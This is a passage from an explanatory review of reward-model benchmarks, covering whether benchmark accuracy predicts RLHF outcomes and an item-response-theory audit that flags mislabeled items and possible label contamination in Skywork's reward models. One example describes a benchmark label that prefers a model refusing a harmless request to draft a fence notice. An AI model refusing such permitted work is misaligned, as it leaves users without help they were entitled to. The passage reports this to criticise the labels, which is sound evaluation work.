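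Shang and colleagues also argue that some errors are harmless. If a reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one but scores both below the policy's average, training will generally make neither more likely. Some errors even help, because a policy that often writes mediocre answers can get stuck on them, and scoring those answers too low can push it towards better ones. The researchers therefore designed a version of accuracy that ignores a ranking error when every wrong answer scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4.

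*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that explain their judgments, and checks whether the explanation is sound as well as whether the verdict is right. On one data set, this stricter score correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.37 for ordinary accuracy. However, the ordinary accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow makes a relationship hard to detect.

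*PoEM* (2026) instead predicts a new policy by combining policies already trained with other reward models. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, a combination of policies trained with five smaller Skywork reward models matched the whole gain in reward. On 325 of 347 prompts, the combination was closer to the real trained policy than a second training run was. The smaller reward models were built on both Qwen and Llama models but trained on the same preference data, which again suggests that shared data can matter across lineages. A developer without suitable existing policies can't use this method in place of a benchmark.

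### Necessary but not sufficient

Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for successful RLHF but not sufficient. There is strong support for the claim that it is not sufficient, but its necessity is a practical rule with exceptions in theory. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model that ranks almost every pair in the wrong order can still train a policy quickly if it gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest. In the PPO experiment, though, the reward models with the lowest benchmark scores did badly, so a benchmark can rule out such models using much less compute than a training run.

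Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a top-scoring reward model instead of using the finished model. In their results, a Llama-based reward model scored 72.6 and trained a policy that scored 54.5. The same recipe applied to Tulu produced a reward model that scored only 68.0, but the policy it trained scored 60.4. This supports building the reward model on the developer's own model. It gives little reason to prefer the top recipe, since a Tulu-based reward model that scored just 55.5 trained the best policy, at 60.7.

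A high benchmark score is not evidence that a policy trained on the reward model will behave well. So developers also have to test the policy during and after training, using a measure other than the reward it was trained to increase.

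## Finding wrong labels and signs of contamination in reward model benchmarks

Wrong labels can also make a benchmark score misleading, because a reward model gains a point whenever it agrees with one. Checking thousands of items by hand would take too long, so Land and Bikel looked for suspicious labels in the pattern of models' answers. They tested 114 models from 2023 to 2026, including six dedicated reward models, on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of these test reward models and AI judges: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The other three are multiple-choice tests: GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, and versions of the mathematics sets MATH and GSM8K.

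### How models' answers reveal a wrong label

Most models fail both mislabeled items and hard items with correct labels. The strongest models do best on the hard items but often do worst on the mislabeled ones, because they score the better answer higher. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method developed for human exams, can separate the two cases because it estimates every model's ability and every item's properties together.

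Land and Bikel use a version with four parameters per item. The probability that a model's choice matches the label is

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The item's difficulty is b, and the curve's steepness is a. The match rate is c for very weak models and d for very strong ones. Suppose an item has four answers, with c = 0.25, a = 2 and b = 0. A model with an ability of 1 matches the label 91% of the time if d is 1, but only 7% of the time if d is 0.05, and such a low rate suggests that the label is wrong.

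Wrong labels could distort the ability estimates, so the researchers first estimated ability from 16,300 items on which better models generally did better. They then kept those estimates fixed and fitted a separate curve to each of 19,164 items.

The value of d alone ranked items poorly, because it was above 0.999 for 12,357 of them. The fitting procedure could also settle on the wrong curve. For example, it gave one mislabeled RewardBench 2 item a d of 0.73, although a falling curve described the answers better. The researchers therefore fitted every item twice more, once with a curve that rises to 1 and once with a curve that falls to 0. For each curve, they averaged the logarithm of the probability it gave to each model's actual result. Their indicator is the falling curve's average minus the rising curve's, and a positive value flags the item.

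In an invented case with eight models, the four weakest match the label and the four strongest reject it. The rising curve cannot go down as ability increases, so its best fit is a flat line at 0.5. This gives each response a probability of 0.5, whose natural logarithm is −0.69. The falling curve can stay near 1 for the weak models and drop to near 0 for the strong ones, so it gives each response a probability of almost 1, whose logarithm is almost 0. The indicator is 0 − (−0.69), or about +0.69, which is roughly its maximum. If the strong models had matched the label and the weak ones had rejected it, the indicator would be about −0.69.

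The method doesn't work on items where all models give the same answer, so Land and Bikel set those items aside. In 27 of them, every generative model had rejected the label. Land and Bikel reviewed these by hand and judged 22 to be mislabeled and 5 to be matters of taste. One of the mislabeled items is in the math section of RewardBench 2, where people had checked every item. Its chosen answer confuses a lowercase c with a capital C.

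### How far to trust a flag

The indicator flagged 874 items, about 5% of those fitted. To check the flags, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the reasoning of models on both sides and had it classify each label as correct, wrong or subjective. It judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The paper's headline figure is 95% precision in the top 200, meaning that 95% of the 200 highest-ranked items were mislabeled, excluding those GPT-5.4 called subjective.

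The indicator caught roughly 700 problem items but also missed about 550, or 3% of the more than 18,000 unflagged items. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models reject the label is much simpler and nearly as precise in the top 200, at 91.5%. Counting rejections by all models gives 73.5%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from relying on strong models, and the curves add a few points.

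GPT-5.4 is a weak point in this check because it is a strong model and one of the 114. When Land and Bikel removed it from the panel, the ranking hardly changed, and precision in the top 100 stayed at 98%. The result therefore doesn't depend on GPT-5.4's answers, but all the strong models could still share a bias. This matters most for RM-Bench, whose hard pairs set a short correct answer against a longer, neatly formatted answer with a flaw. If strong models simply favor long answers, they will reject correct labels there, and GPT-5.4 may make the same mistake. The indicator flagged 32% of RM-Bench's hard chat pairs, compared with 15% of the easy ones. But the researchers also read every item with an indicator above 0.05, except those in GPQA, and found that many of the short answers really were bad. For one prompt that asked for a program, the chosen answer only restated the task in one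 sentence.

The method assumes that stronger models are more likely to match a correct label. GPQA Diamond shows how this can fail. Experts wrote and checked its questions, so Land and Bikel presumed all its labels were correct, but the indicator flagged 6 of 165. On those questions, weak models seemed to guess almost at random, while strong ones converged on a plausible alternative. Either distractors designed to fool non-experts or an error that the experts missed could cause this, and the models' answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

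Giving each model a single ability score is another simplification. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) points out that one item can depend on several abilities. For example, a question meant to test for age bias may also require keeping track of who is who in a story. With a single score, a model that is strong in mathematics but poor at safety judgments could be rated as strong overall, and its error on a safety item could be mistaken for evidence that the label is wrong.

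Precision also fell when fewer models were used. In the top 100, it was 97% with 57 models, 90% with 29, and 71% with 7, where counting rejections did slightly better, at 75%. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, found a similar problem in simulations based on six benchmarks. Fitting methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable results about individual items when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. They did not test the two-stage method used in the audit, so their results call for caution but do not refute it. When the audit's researchers hid 10% of the responses, the fitted curves predicted them better than each item's average did, though the fit was worst on the subsets with the most detected mislabels.

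Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, had already used models' answers to find faulty questions, with a simpler signal. They flagged a question if models that got it right tended to do badly on the others. Human reviewers examined 50 flagged questions from each of nine benchmarks and confirmed faults in 84% of them on the benchmark with the highest rate. Human review is stronger evidence than GPT-5.4's verdicts, but the two precision figures are not directly comparable, because the benchmarks differ and Truong and colleagues also counted grading faults, such as software that accepts "$7" but not "$7.00". Land and Bikel tried a related correlation on their own data. It matched their indicator's precision in the top 100 but had only 88% precision in the top 200, so the advantage of their method appears further down the list.

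### Flags in RewardBench 2

The audit covered 1,385 items from five of the six domains of RewardBench 2, Land's own earlier benchmark, leaving out Ties. After removing a few uninformative items, the researchers got these results:

| Domain | Items fitted | Flagged (indicator above 0) | Share flagged | Strongly flagged (above 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 112 | 23 | 21% | 8 |
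| Factuality | 380 | 37 | 10% | 20 |
| Focus | 406 | 42 | 10% | 22 |
| Math | 147 | 13 | 9% | 7 |
| Safety | 328 | 24 | 7% | 6 |

The overall rate for RewardBench 2 is 10%, the highest of the seven benchmarks. It is 4% for the first RewardBench and under 1% for the two mathematics tests. This may be partly because most RewardBench 2 items have three rejected answers, and the label is wrong if any one of them is better than the chosen answer.

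A flagged item may not be an error. Land and Bikel call the flagged items a review queue, and *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also cites the method as a way to prioritize items for auditing. When the researchers read the 20 strongly flagged factuality items, only about half were factual mislabels. In the rest, either the chosen answer was correct and models had preferred a smoother one, or the answers had different faults.

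Some of the low scores on precise instruction following may come from bad labels. One item requires the word "aside" in the fifteenth sentence. The chosen answer has it in the fifth of its closing notes, while a rejected answer has it just after the fourteenth point of a numbered list. But even if every flag in this domain were correct, only a fifth of the items would have bad labels, and many reward models get more than half of the items wrong.

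A few bad items can matter a lot when the leading models have similar scores. Truong and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, where about 5% of questions were invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on the original questions and second after researchers revised them.

### Where wrong labels come from

Land and Bikel trace most of the errors to rules that label answers mechanically. In the first RewardBench, for example, a user asks for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbor about a shared fence. The chosen answer refuses and recommends a lawyer. The rejected answer provides a template, explains that it does not come from a lawyer and also recommends consulting one. The rule of preferring refusals makes sense for dangerous requests but not for this one. A reward model trained on such labels would teach a policy to refuse harmless requests.

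Other errors come from older data sets. One JudgeBench item asks how far a hawk's prey travels along a curved path as it falls. The original problem had the correct answer, 209.1 meters, but the ten-option version in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, lists 198.7 meters as correct, and JudgeBench copied that key. Its chosen answer gives 198.7 and its rejected answer 202.7, so a reward model gets a point for preferring one wrong answer to another.

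Some items have no single best answer. One is a request for a creative slogan for an environmental charity. The chosen answer is "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time", and the rejected one is a more poetic line about nature's symphony. Land and Bikel note that such pairs can still be useful for training, where the noise averages out over many examples. In a benchmark, a reward model gains or loses a point on each pair over a matter of taste.

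### A reward model that agrees with wrong labels

Wrong labels can help detect label contamination, because a reward model that has learned a benchmark's labels will reproduce the wrong ones too, while one that judges well should reject them. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with flagged labels 78% of the time on the four preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. Its agreement did not stand out on the multiple-choice tests.

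The direct effect on its score is probably small. Strongly flagged items make up about 5% of the RewardBench 2 items tested, so agreeing with 40% more of them would add only about 2 points. But a reward model that had learned the wrong labels from a benchmark would have learned the correct ones too, which could raise its score much more.

Land and Bikel leave two explanations open: accidental contamination and over-optimization for particular benchmarks. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe collecting 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, and benchmark builders use some of the same kinds of data, so contamination could have happened by accident. Over-optimization is a form of the metric capture that Malik and colleagues suspected with the first RewardBench. Developers can cause it without training on a benchmark's items, by creating similar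 data or keeping whichever version of their model scores best. The models' answers are consistent with either explanation, and Skywork has not released the training data. The company does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. Liu and colleagues credit the high scores to the amount of data and to careful selection by people and language models.

Skywork's second generation of reward models had drawn suspicion before the audit. In July 2025, zhilin123 tested several of them on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, which end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times. Removing the instruction and the repeated letters should make little difference to a reward model that judges the content, but an experimental version of the Llama model, trained on extra pairs whose labels Skywork had reversed, fell by 13.6 points. The ordinary version fell by only 4.6, about as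 much as Skywork's other models. Land and Bikel's name for the model could refer to either version. The two results support each other if they tested the experimental version, but the earlier test gives little reason to suspect the ordinary one.

### Whether reward models specialize in style

Land and Bikel also claim in their abstract that reward models specialize in stylistic preference over factual knowledge, but their measurements support a narrower claim. They estimated each model's ability on each part of the benchmarks and compared it with that model's average. The six reward models did better than their average on preference benchmarks, especially RewardBench 2 and the safety part of RM-Bench, and worse on the mathematics tests. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale where the standard deviation across models is 1, and the researchers call them "consistent but modest".

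The comparison also does not separate style from knowledge. RewardBench 2 includes factuality and math, so a reward model cannot do well on it by judging style alone. On the multiple-choice tests, the researchers had reward models score each option as if it were a chatbot's reply, a format that may be unfamiliar to models trained on full answers. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the pattern "format-specific specialization", which fits this evidence better than the claim in the abstract.

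### Advice to benchmark builders

Land and Bikel recommend that builders inspect the items with the most disagreement before release and recheck any labels taken from older data sets. They also advise against mechanical rules that reward surface compliance instead of a good answer. After release, maintainers can rerun the indicator as stronger models are tested, using answers that other evaluators have already collected. To make this easier, Land and Bikel published their models' answers and a list of suspect items.

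They separately advise teams whose reward model agrees unusually often with labels that strong models reject. Before treating a high score as general progress, these teams should check whether their training data overlaps with public benchmarks, and review how they generated synthetic data and chose the final model.
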